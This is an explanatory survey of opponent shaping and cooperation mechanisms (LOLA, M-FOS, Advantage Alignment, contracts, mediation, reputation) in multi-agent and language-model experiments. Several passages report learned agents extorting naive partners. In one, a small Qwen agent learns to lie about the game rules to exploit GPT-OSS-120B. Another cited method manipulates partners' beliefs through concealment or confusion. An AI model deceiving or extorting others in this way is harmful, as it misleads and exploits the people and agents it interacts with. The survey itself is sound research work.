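An independent learner reduces both $c$ and $r$, because both lower its score. LOLA favours reciprocity over unconditional cooperation because its extra term is zero for $c$ but $2\eta(2 - r)$ for $r$, where $\eta$ is the partner's step size. Reciprocating makes cooperation more attractive to the partner, and agent 1 gains when its partner cooperates. At $q = 0.5$ and $r = 0$, the ordinary term for $r$ is −0.5 and the extra term is $4\eta$, so LOLA raises $r$ if $\eta$ is above 1/8. Once $r$ passes 1/2, the partner's slope turns positive and it starts learning to cooperate.

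Foerster and colleagues found this in practice. They subtracted 3 from each payoff in the prisoner's dilemma table, so the scores given here have 3 added back. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94 points a round and learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 1.02 points and 21% for independent learners. When LOLA estimated its gradients from sampled games, its figures fell to 1.83 and 66%. In Coins, the board game in which taking the other player's colour hurts that player, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when the agents inferred each other's policies from observed moves.

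### When both agents try to shape

LOLA assumes that the partner is an independent learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to the other's shaping.

The game of chicken shows how badly this can turn out. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1, but if neither does, both lose 100. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found that LOLA learned to go straight, which pressured independent learners into swerving and earned it 0.94 points a round. When two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged −86, which means they crashed in about 86% of rounds.

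Later methods tried to fix this. COLA replaces LOLA's assumption with two update rules that are consistent with each other. Stable opponent shaping blends LOLA with a more stable look-ahead rule, which has strong convergence guarantees according to *LOQA* (2024). But *Leading the Pack* (2023) notes that such methods still assume access to the partner's parameters. A company can get this access when it trains both agents, but rarely when a competitor trains the other one.

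### Treating the partner's learning as a longer game

Lu, Willi and colleagues removed the need for a formula describing how the partner learns. Their method, M-FOS, treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game:

1. The agents start with fresh policies and play an episode, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.
2. The partner updates its policy by whatever rule it uses.
3. The shaper looks at what happened and chooses its own policy for the next episode.
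4. After many episodes (100 in the matrix games), a standard learning algorithm adjusts the shaper to raise its total reward across all of them. The partner then starts again from scratch.

The shaper learns by trial and error which behaviour leads its partner to learn in ways that increase the shaper's reward. It can also plan much further ahead than LOLA, which looks only one update ahead. M-FOS saw both agents' policies in matrix games but used the record of play in Coins. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified the design into a single network, SHAPER, whose memory carries over from one episode to the next.

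Against an independent learner, M-FOS learned to exploit its partner rather than cooperate. It received 2.49 per round and its partner received 0.86, on a scale where mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 2 and mutual defection gives each a reward of 1.

Part of the explanation is a strategy called extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. With $c = 0$ and $r = 3/4$ in the notation above, the agent never cooperates after its partner defects and cooperates three-quarters of the time after its partner cooperates. A partner that always cooperates earns 1.5 points, more than the 1 point it would earn by always defecting, so a learner that follows its own interest will cooperate. The extorter earns 2.25 points, so its gain over mutual defection is 2.5 times its partner's.

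Extortion by a fixed strategy can't push a partner's payoff below 1, because the partner can guarantee itself at least 1 by always defecting. M-FOS pushed its partner's payoff below 1 by changing its strategy faster than the partner could adjust. It played tit-for-tat until the partner had become cooperative, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. When the researchers gave the partner a near-perfect response to each new policy, M-FOS fell back on ordinary extortion and earned 2.29.

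M-FOS also exploited LOLA, earning 2.27 to LOLA's 0.91 when trained with a genetic algorithm. Foerster and colleagues had earlier found that a more elaborate version of LOLA, designed to anticipate a LOLA partner, gained nothing by it, but they left open whether a broader search would find a way to exploit LOLA. When the researchers trained M-FOS with a policy gradient method instead, both agents earned about 1.98, so even a capable learner may not discover how to exploit LOLA.

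Two M-FOS agents cooperated almost fully, scoring 1.99 points each, and mostly played tit-for-tat. They needed a training schedule that began with independent learners as partners and gradually replaced them with the other M-FOS agent.

### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues developed for small networks, needs only a change to the number that ordinary policy gradient training already uses. That number is the advantage, the amount by which an action's result beats what the agent expected in that situation. For agent 1 at time $t$, the method replaces the advantage $A^1_t$ with

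$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k.$$

Here $A^2_t$ is the partner's current advantage, the sum is over agent 1's past advantages with recent ones weighted most heavily, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term.

The formula assumes that the partner chooses actions more often when they lead to better results for the partner. If agent 1 has been doing well, the partner's recent actions were probably good for agent 1. If agent 1 makes the partner better off now, those actions become more valuable to the partner, so it will choose them more often.

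This example uses the prisoner's dilemma table with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and counts only the current round's payoffs. If agent 1 has been cooperating half the time, cooperating now gives it 0.5 less than expected and gives its partner 1 more. Defecting does the opposite. If agent 1's advantage in each of the last two rounds was +1 because its partner cooperated, the discounted sum is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and the extra term for cooperating is 0.9 × 1 × 1.71 = 1.54.

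| Agent 1's last two advantages | Training signal for cooperating | Training signal for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 (good treatment) | −0.5 + 1.54 = 1.04 | 0.5 − 1.54 = −1.04 |
| 0, 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1, −1 (bad treatment) | −0.5 − 1.54 = −2.04 | 0.5 + 1.54 = 2.04 |

Training makes agent 1 more likely to cooperate after good treatment and more likely to defect after bad treatment. The policy can learn this as a rule because its input includes the history of the game. However, the sum counts all of agent 1's gains as good treatment, including points it gained by exploiting its partner.

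Agents still drift to defection if the strength $\beta$ is too small. Setting it too high means an agent can increase the extra term by making its own results worse, since two negative numbers have a positive product. Piche and colleagues used the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greedy play, which ranged from 0.5 to 2 depending on the game.

### Training language models to reciprocate

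Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models and tested it on three games. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B. In another, Split No-Comm, agents divided hats, books and balls without exchanging messages, and the value of each item to each agent was public.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, is designed to require communication. In each of ten rounds, two agents divide ten coins. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. Each agent sends one message, and then each claims a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the agents receive coins in proportion to their claims. Both agents then see both hands and both claims, so each can tell whether the other lied or was greedy.

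The best joint plan is to report hands honestly and give every coin to the winner, which averages 50 points per agent. If both agents always claim every coin, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

Independent learning led every model the researchers trained, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, to play greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of the models started out more cooperative and became greedy during training. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to tell the truth about their hands but still claim all the coins.

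For Advantage Alignment, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B eight times on each game. Half of the training games were against stored earlier versions of the same agent. To estimate advantages, they ran several games with the same random deals and compared each result with the average of the others, so that a lucky hand didn't look like good play. These are the average scores per round in Trust-and-Split:

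| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards with summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a greedy partner, the Advantage Alignment agents did almost as well as greedy agents would have. An Advantage Alignment agent's partner also did better by cooperating (37.1) than by being greedy (30.0). However, when paired with copies of themselves, Advantage Alignment agents scored lower than unconditional cooperators, which scored 49.9.

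The agents also took some advantage of generous partners. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134 against an agent that always cooperated, which earned 103. Against an agent that always claimed everything, they earned 82.0 and their opponent earned 86.5. When the agent that always cooperated faced the same opponent, it earned 68.3 and the opponent earned 141.7. Prompting the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in either negotiation game.

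### Can a new learner exploit them?

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to beat frozen opponents. The first opponent was GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, and the new agent, a much smaller Qwen model, began to exploit it in Trust-and-Split after about 50 training steps. One of the agent's tricks was to claim, when it held scissors against rock, that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and should get them. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such lies about the rules. It spent its reasoning on arithmetic and did not consider whether its partner might be deceiving it. An agent trained against GPT-5 nano learned a similar exploit after about 150 steps, although the researchers could afford only one run.

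New agents trained against the frozen Advantage Alignment agents found no way to exploit them and learned to cooperate. This is good evidence of robustness, but it covers only the strategies that one learning algorithm found, and the researchers give no worst-case guarantee.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time, with three training runs for each version:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
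|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the shared-deal baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the alignment term ($\beta = 0$) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Greedy play, for comparison | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

The alignment term was the only component that mattered in all three games. Playing against earlier versions of the agent was essential in Split No-Comm, and the baseline was essential in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free-form messages make results noisy.

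Training was unreliable, with two of the eight runs in each negotiation game ending in greedy play. If the two failures in Trust-and-Split scored about 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, so the reported average of 41.6 combines runs that nearly solved the game with runs that failed. In the failed runs, the probabilities that the model used to generate text drifted from those that the training code computed, and the model began to break the required format. A developer can detect this and start again, but each run on Trust-and-Split takes about 48 hours on one H100 chip.

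The method also failed to transfer to a second model family, so its only positive results come from a single Qwen model. With Qwen's prompt and settings, all three runs on Olmo3 7B broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. The researchers did not tune the settings for Olmo, and better settings might have prevented this.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the original small-network version but could not obtain its published prisoner's dilemma result in any of six runs. This is another reason for caution, although they had to rebuild the experiment without released code and guess the payoffs, so the failure may lie in their reconstruction. Piche and colleagues have released their code, which should make their results easier to check.

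### More than two agents

Advantage Alignment extends to more agents by adding one term for each partner. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a simulated economy of companies and investors. A company that spends money on reducing climate risk bears the full cost, but every company benefits. Under the simulator's default settings, even very strong incentives to care about the climate barely changed the outcome. The researchers therefore made climate spending 70 times as effective, which turned the simulation into a social dilemma.

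Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than the other methods. Agents trained on summed rewards did well only with up to two companies and two investors, probably because credit assignment becomes too hard in larger groups. Advantage Alignment kept working in larger groups, up to the tested limit of 10.

Duque and colleagues suggest that part of the method's success comes from an error early in training. The agents' estimates of expected reward lag behind their improving performance, so their recent advantages look positive on average. Under the formula, this counts as being treated well by everyone, so agents are rewarded for helping everyone, much as they would be with summed rewards. The effect fades as the estimates catch up, but by then the agents may already be cooperating. This probably can't explain the language-model results, because Piche and colleagues compared games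 played at the same time, so there was no lag.

### Cooperation through mutual extortion

Weis and colleagues, at Google, obtained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without any of these methods, by training agents half the time against another learner and half the time against random fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy was a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The learning agents maximised only their own rewards.

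The explanation depends on in-context learning, in which an agent adapts within a single game to what it has seen so far, without changing its parameters. The researchers tested the explanation in three steps.

They first trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. It learned to adapt within each game, working out which strategy it was facing and settling on the best reply before the game ended.

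They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned extortion. Since the frozen agent always moved towards its best reply, the new agent could make cooperation the best reply and keep most of the benefit, as M-FOS did to independent learners.

Finally, they trained two extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative. As in the earlier example, if both agents cooperate three-quarters of the time after the other cooperates and never after a defection, cooperation dies out. But each agent can gain by cooperating more. An extra cooperative move loses it 1 point but has a three-quarters chance of prompting a cooperative move worth 2 points, for an average net gain of half a point. Both agents respond to this incentive, within each game and through their training updates.

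This account also fits the two versions that ended in mutual defection. Agents that never met the fixed strategies had no reason to learn to adapt during a game, so their partners had no adaptation to shape. Agents that knew their partner's identity from the start could pick a response without watching how it played, so the partner had little influence over them.

Language models already adapt to what they see in a conversation, so Weis and colleagues hope that training them with varied partners will have the same effect. They have shown this effect only for small networks in one two-action game. Language models may start with different habits because they have learned from human text. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, agents trained without the alignment term still played greedily when earlier versions of themselves were added as partners. This doesn't contradict Weis and colleagues'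 result, because those earlier versions were much less varied than random strategies.

### Shaping as a means of exploitation

Opponent shaping does not inherently favour cooperation. The shaper seeks its own reward, and it usually gets the most by exploiting a partner that learns naively.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, showed that language models can do this to each other. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts the model-free approach to the small model Gemma 2. The partner updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included the last round's moves and a count of how often each outcome had occurred. These are the average rewards per round after training:

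| Game | Two independent learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies (one wins what the other loses) | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with the shaper paid most for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the partner ended up cooperating almost all the time with a shaper that almost always defected. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back, held steady long enough to keep its partner cooperating, and then gradually stopped cooperating. Giving an independent learner the same extra information in its prompt was not enough to produce this effect. Shaping also worked on partners that began by mostly defecting.

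In the last two rows, the same ability produced good outcomes. In the stag hunt, the shaper gained most by leading its partner to the better equilibrium. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the researchers changed the shaper's rewards so that it preferred mutual cooperation, and its partner learned to cooperate even though the partner's own payoffs had not changed. But this result was sensitive to the choice of reward. When the shaper instead received the sum of both agents' payoffs, the pair moved towards an outcome in which the shaper cooperated and its partner defected.

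The agents most at risk are those that keep training on data from their interactions with others. Freezing an agent's parameters after deployment stops others from influencing its training, but they can still exploit it. Weis and colleagues' frozen agent was open to extortion because it adapted within each game, and GPT-OSS-120B lost out because it believed what it read. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) targets a partner's beliefs directly by calculating how an agent's actions will change them over several steps. The agent's reward determines whether it pursues cooperation, concealment or confusion.

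A better protection is to train agents against shapers so that they learn to resist being shaped. M-FOS agents and those trained by Weis and colleagues both reached cooperation this way. This method requires the developer to anticipate the kinds of shaping the agent will meet.

### Learning the update rule itself

Shaping methods differ greatly in what they must know about the partner, and this decides where a developer can use them:

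| Method | What it must know about the partner | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Its parameters (or an estimate from its moves), payoffs and learning rule | Costly second derivatives |
| M-FOS | Its policy in matrix games, or the record of play in larger ones | Many trials with a partner that starts learning afresh |
| ShapeLLM | Only the record of play | The same repeated trials |
| Advantage Alignment | Its advantages, and therefore its rewards, during training | Nothing about the partner after training |
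| Weis and colleagues' mixed training | Only the record of play | A pool of fixed strategies and another learner |

Lee and colleagues wanted an agent that could keep learning after deployment without inside information. Their method, DUOS, trains a second network to act as the agent's learning rule. After each 20-round match, this network takes as input the agent's own experience, including how often the partner cooperated in each situation, and adjusts the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. They trained the rule to maximise the agent's return over 100 matches, starting from a random policy each time. Partners were copies of the agent (40%), independent learners (40%), and agents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected (10% each). They trained the rule further against agents built to exploit it.

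In the prisoner's dilemma, the finished DUOS rule led an independent learner to cooperate in 93% of rounds while cooperating in only 16% itself. When the researchers froze DUOS's policy after the first match, the partner cooperated only 14% of the time, so its cooperation depended on how DUOS kept changing its play. By contrast, two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in more than 99% of rounds by the end.

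When DUOS trained against a copy of itself, the researchers credited each agent with the average of both agents' returns. This makes cooperation the better choice, as summing their rewards does, so the cooperation between copies did not come from self-interest alone. The result shows that one learned rule can exploit outsiders and cooperate with copies, but it doesn't show that selfish training would have produced the same behaviour.

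DUOS had the best average score in a tournament of shaping methods across five games. In Coins, however, its rule was ordinary policy gradient learning, with no sign of shaping. In chicken, it used the rule it had learned on the prisoner's dilemma and mostly crashed against M-FOS and SHAPER because neither side gave way.

In the same tournament, different shapers did poorly against one another. Mutual cooperation in its prisoner's dilemma gave each agent 3 points a round, and mutual defection gave each 1. M-FOS and SHAPER scored about 1.4 each when they played each other, and DUOS and M-FOS scored 1.73 and 2.00. Some of this shortfall comes from the early matches, when the agents were still learning. But the researchers had trained these versions of M-FOS and SHAPER only against independent learners, so neither had met a partner that was trying to shape it back. Mutual extortion can lead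 to cooperation when agents train together, but if two companies each train a shaper against learners that are easy to shape, the two shapers may score little better than they would under mutual defection.

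## Changing the rules so that cooperation pays

A company that runs a marketplace for AI agents usually can't train the agents that visit it, but it can decide how they meet, what they learn about one another, and which agreements it will enforce. A cooperation mechanism is a change to these conditions that can make cooperation in the interest of selfish agents. Tewolde and colleagues count a change as a cooperation mechanism only if it leaves agents free to act as they would have in the original game and adds no payoff from outside, which rules out subsidising cooperators.

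### Four mechanisms in the prisoner's dilemma

The first mechanism is repetition. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger can deter defection when the chance of another round is at least one half.

In a reputation system, agents change partners every round, but each agent sees how its new partner has treated others. Online buyers rely on the same kind of information when they check a seller's ratings. An agent that defects gains a point now but may later meet partners that refuse to cooperate with it.

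Mediation lets an agent delegate its decision to a third party, the mediator, whose full plan is public. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. If agent 2 delegates, agent 1 gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by choosing its own action. If agent 2 doesn't delegate, agent 1 gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other agent delegates.

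A contract moves payoffs between agents according to what they do. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, give an example in which a defector pays its partner 1.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

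Each agent now earns half a point more by cooperating, whatever its partner does. With a payment of $t$, an agent whose partner cooperates earns 2 by cooperating and $3 - t$ by defecting. If its partner defects, it earns $t$ by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Any payment above 1 therefore makes cooperation dominant, and neither agent pays when both cooperate.

Selfish agents have a reason to sign the contract because they expect 2 points each with it and 1 without it. The need for both signatures matters because promises of payment don't solve the prisoner's dilemma if each agent can commit to them without the other's consent, according to a 2005 result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie that Tewolde and colleagues cite.

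### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If every player prefers some combination of actions to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then each mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the players the payoffs of that combination. For repetition and reputation, the chance of further rounds must also be high enough. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means it doesn't depend on threats a player would be unwilling to carry out.

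The proofs all use a version of grim trigger in which the punishment is a return to the original equilibrium. A mediator can apply this punishment within a single round. With a contract, the agents return to the original equilibrium if any agent refuses to sign.

The proof for reputation requires a record of more than the partner's own games. Suppose agent B defected against agent C last round. B should keep its good reputation if it was punishing C for cheating someone earlier, and lose it if C had done nothing wrong. To tell the difference, an agent has to see C's earlier games, and sometimes those of C's partners too. If agents can see only their partner's own games, cooperation can still be a Nash equilibrium, but the threats that support it may not be credible.

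The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that agents will reach it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. For example, if agent 2 refuses a contract, signing it has no effect for agent 1, so both may refuse and then defect.

### How well language models used the mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues compared the mechanisms in practice by testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. These six models made more than 50,000 decisions and were always told to maximise their own points. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, and a trust game.

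Under repetition and reputation, agents saw the previous three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Under mediation and contracts, each agent designed and proposed a mediator or contract, and all the agents voted for any proposals they approved of. They then chose whether to use the winning proposal, and a contract took effect only if every agent accepted it.

The table gives average payoffs on the scale from 0 (all defect) to 1 (all cooperate).

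| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with deeper histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own games only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
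| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Most of contracts' average lead comes from their results in the public goods game. They tied with mediation in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did best in the trust game. A designer working on a particular application should therefore give more weight to results from the most similar game than to the average.

Contracts probably did well because one good proposal was often enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as free-riding, no matter what the other players did. The models usually accepted the winning contract, and after that the best move was easy to find. Mediation left more room for error because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator.

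### Why reputation lagged

Reputation can encourage cooperation only if a good record leads to better treatment. In these experiments, models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They did punish bad records, defecting 80–100% of the time against a partner that had just defected.

Bad records also built up early. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini versions free-rode or undercut its partner at least half the time. Later partners saw those moves and had to interpret them. The models' written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of cases, far more often than under any other mechanism.

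More information made this worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting the deeper histories from three rounds to two raised the score from 0.36 to 0.54, which fits the earlier finding that long records reduce cooperation. Lowering the chance of another round from 80% to 70% also raised the score, to 0.47, although it should have weakened the incentive to protect a reputation. The models were therefore not responding mainly to the value of future rounds.

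Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what has changed and use that to decide what to do. A contract states the new payoffs, whereas a reputation system requires the agent to interpret other agents' histories. The reputation system tested also gave agents no way to agree on which defections were justified. A platform that labelled each agent as in good or bad standing under a published rule might do much better, so the low scores shouldn't count against reputation systems in general. Similarly, the high scores for contracts and mediation may depend on the procedure for proposing and voting.

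### What happens when successful models spread

A mechanism also needs to keep working as users switch to the agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues' population simulation, which starts with equal shares of the six models, uses replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory. At each step, a model's share $x_i$ changes according to its average payoff $u_i$ against the current population:

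$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i\,e^{0.1u_i}}{\sum_j x_j\,e^{0.1u_j}}.$$

Small advantages add up over the 1,000 steps. If one model always earns 0.05 points more than another, the ratio of their shares grows by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150.

Without a mechanism, this selection lowered the average score across the four games from 0.07 to 0.02. With a mechanism, it raised the average to 0.99 for repetition and to about 1 for mediation and contracts. The researchers did not run this test for reputation, because partners change and there are no fixed pairings to score.

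The rise came from a change in the mix of models in the population, since no model learned anything during the simulation. Models that used a mechanism badly earned less, and their share of the population shrank. Under mediation in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-4o averaged 1.31 points against the initial population, while Claude averaged 2.08. As the weaker players disappeared, the remaining models met more partners that returned their cooperation, but those that had profited from others' mistakes lost that income. In one public goods simulation with contracts, Qwen3-30B began as the second-highest earner and finished as the second-lowest.

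This is good evidence that these mechanisms reward cooperation among the models tested. It doesn't show that they would withstand an agent trained to exploit them, because the simulation includes only the six original models. Tewolde describes tests against such agents as ongoing work.

### Who gets the gains from a contract

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a stronger result for contracts when one agent can propose any contract and the others can only accept or refuse it. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium then maximises collective welfare. In the two-agent case, this is because the responder alone decides whether the contract takes effect, so it has no reason to refuse one that makes it better off.

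This result also covers cases where the outcome with the best total would leave someone worse off without compensation. In one simulation, an ambulance is stuck behind cars approaching a merge. For each step of delay, the ambulance loses 100 points and each car loses 1. The cars lose points by making way, but the ambulance can compensate them and still be better off.

The drawback is that the proposer can keep almost the whole gain from cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a responder that refuses the contract earns 1 point. The proposer can therefore offer a contract with both the 1.5-point penalty for defecting and a signing fee of just under 1 point from the responder. Both agents then cooperate, but the proposer gets almost 3 points and the responder barely more than 1.

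The language models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments voted on their contracts, but their payoffs were also unequal. In the public goods game, each player earns 1 if all defect and 1.5 if all cooperate. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, while Claude averaged 0.85, less than it would have earned if every player had defected. Claude's result varied widely between runs.

A platform can limit inequality by capping payments, although a low cap may rule out the contracts that produce the highest total payoff. Letting several agents make proposals instead can bring back inefficient equilibria, as Christoffersen and colleagues show. The operator could also set the split itself, perhaps with a rule learned from human votes.

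Agents also need careful training to use contracts. Standard reinforcement learning worked well in simple games but often failed in Cleanup and Harvest, the apple-collecting games described earlier. An agent that hasn't yet learned to play under a contract can't tell whether the contract is any good. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore spent most of training teaching agents to act under randomly drawn contracts, and only then trained them to propose and accept contracts. In nearly all of the complex games, the total reward was at least as high as when a single controller ran every agent. However, the researchers decided in advance what each contract could pay for, such as removing a piece of waste in Cleanup, and the agents chose only the price. In a less familiar setting, finding the right action to pay for may be harder than setting the price.

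### Agents that pay one another

Agents can also transfer reward to one another without a contract. The simplest version is gifting, in which an agent can give away some of its reward when it makes its move. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved that gifting adds no new pure-strategy equilibria (those in which agents don't randomise) to a one-round game. An agent can't make its gift depend on its partner's simultaneous move, so it always earns more by giving nothing. Gifting therefore can't solve the one-round prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, gifting made selfish learners more likely to cooperate. They gave gifts early in training and stopped once they had settled on an equilibrium.

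A payment can change behaviour if it depends on what the partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent loses 1 point by cooperating and its partner gains 2, so both benefit if the partner pays between 1 and 2 points for it. Learning to make such payments is difficult because they benefit the payer only once the recipient has changed its behaviour, often many games later. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with LIO, a form of opponent shaping that works through payments. Each agent has a second network that decides what to pay others for their actions. After the recipients have learned from these payments, LIO then adjusts the network to increase the payer's reward from the game, minus what it paid out.

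Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They also tested a game in which one agent must pull a lever, which loses it 1 point, before another can leave through a door and collect 10. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9, whereas ordinary learners scored a negative total. In Cleanup, one LIO agent learned to clean the river while the other collected the apples and rewarded the first.

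When the partner can't give rewards in return, the results are less equal. In the prisoner's dilemma, a LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner defected and gave its partner points for cooperating. Before these transfers, the LIO agent gets 3 points and its partner gets 0. A transfer of just over 1 point is enough to keep the partner cooperating, so the LIO agent can keep nearly all of the gain. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from misusing incentives in this way.

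### Incentives when payoffs change

A fixed payment can stop working if the stakes change. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma becomes ten times larger, defecting against a cooperator gains 10 points instead of 1, so a 1.5-point penalty no longer deters it.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by calculating the incentive from the rewards themselves. In DRIVE, the paper's method, an agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The sender adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it has sent.

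If agent 1 keeps defecting against a cooperator, it reports 3, its partner's average is 0, and the reply is −3. This lowers agent 1's reward to 0 and raises its partner's to 3, swapping their payoffs. An agent facing a cooperator now earns 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Facing a defector, it earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore dominant, and it stays dominant if all the payoffs grow or shrink together.

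Altmann and colleagues trained agents on the prisoner's dilemma, Coins and a 12-agent version of Harvest while the size of the rewards rose, decayed, jumped or oscillated. DRIVE kept its level of cooperation except for brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. LIO maintained its performance in four-player Coins but deteriorated in the other games. MATE, which uses fixed payments, matched DRIVE when rewards were stable, but when they changed it did worse in some cases than ordinary independent learning.

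DRIVE depends on honest reports, and agents have a reason to lie. An agent that understates its average sends back a lower number, which raises its own adjusted reward and lowers that of the agent it is replying to. Every agent must also train on its adjusted reward, which a self-interested developer could ignore. The method therefore suits agents with a single owner better than agents in an open market, unless the platform can measure the rewards and make the transfers itself.

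### Enforcing an agreement

Someone has to enforce a contract or run a mediator, and a contract also requires someone who can tell what each agent did. In a matrix game, this takes one line of code. It is harder when agents negotiate in ordinary language and one of them has to deliver first.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a board game to study such agreements. Two language models cross a grid of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so they often need each other's help. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip it has left, but scores nothing if it doesn't reach the goal. In one version of the game, a player can promise to pay for its partner's later moves, but the promise isn't enforced.

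The researchers compared different ways of making agreements binding. In one, a judge model turns the negotiated deal into a list of squares and payers. Once both players approve the list, the software transfers the chips automatically, and a player that no longer has the chips it owes scores zero. In another, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and the judge rereads the whole negotiation every turn to decide whether the agreement covers the move. This method can handle agreements that don't fit a template, but ambiguous wording causes disputes.

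A third type of contract deals with unequal bargaining positions. On some boards, the red player can reach the goal alone and score 70, while the blue player scores 0 without help. If they swap chips one for one, both can score 70, but the red player gains nothing from the swap. The blue player can offer some of its points in return. If it gives 10, the players finish with 80 and 60, and both score more than they would have alone. The blue player can give at most 20 points, so it keeps at least 50 if both finish by the shortest route.

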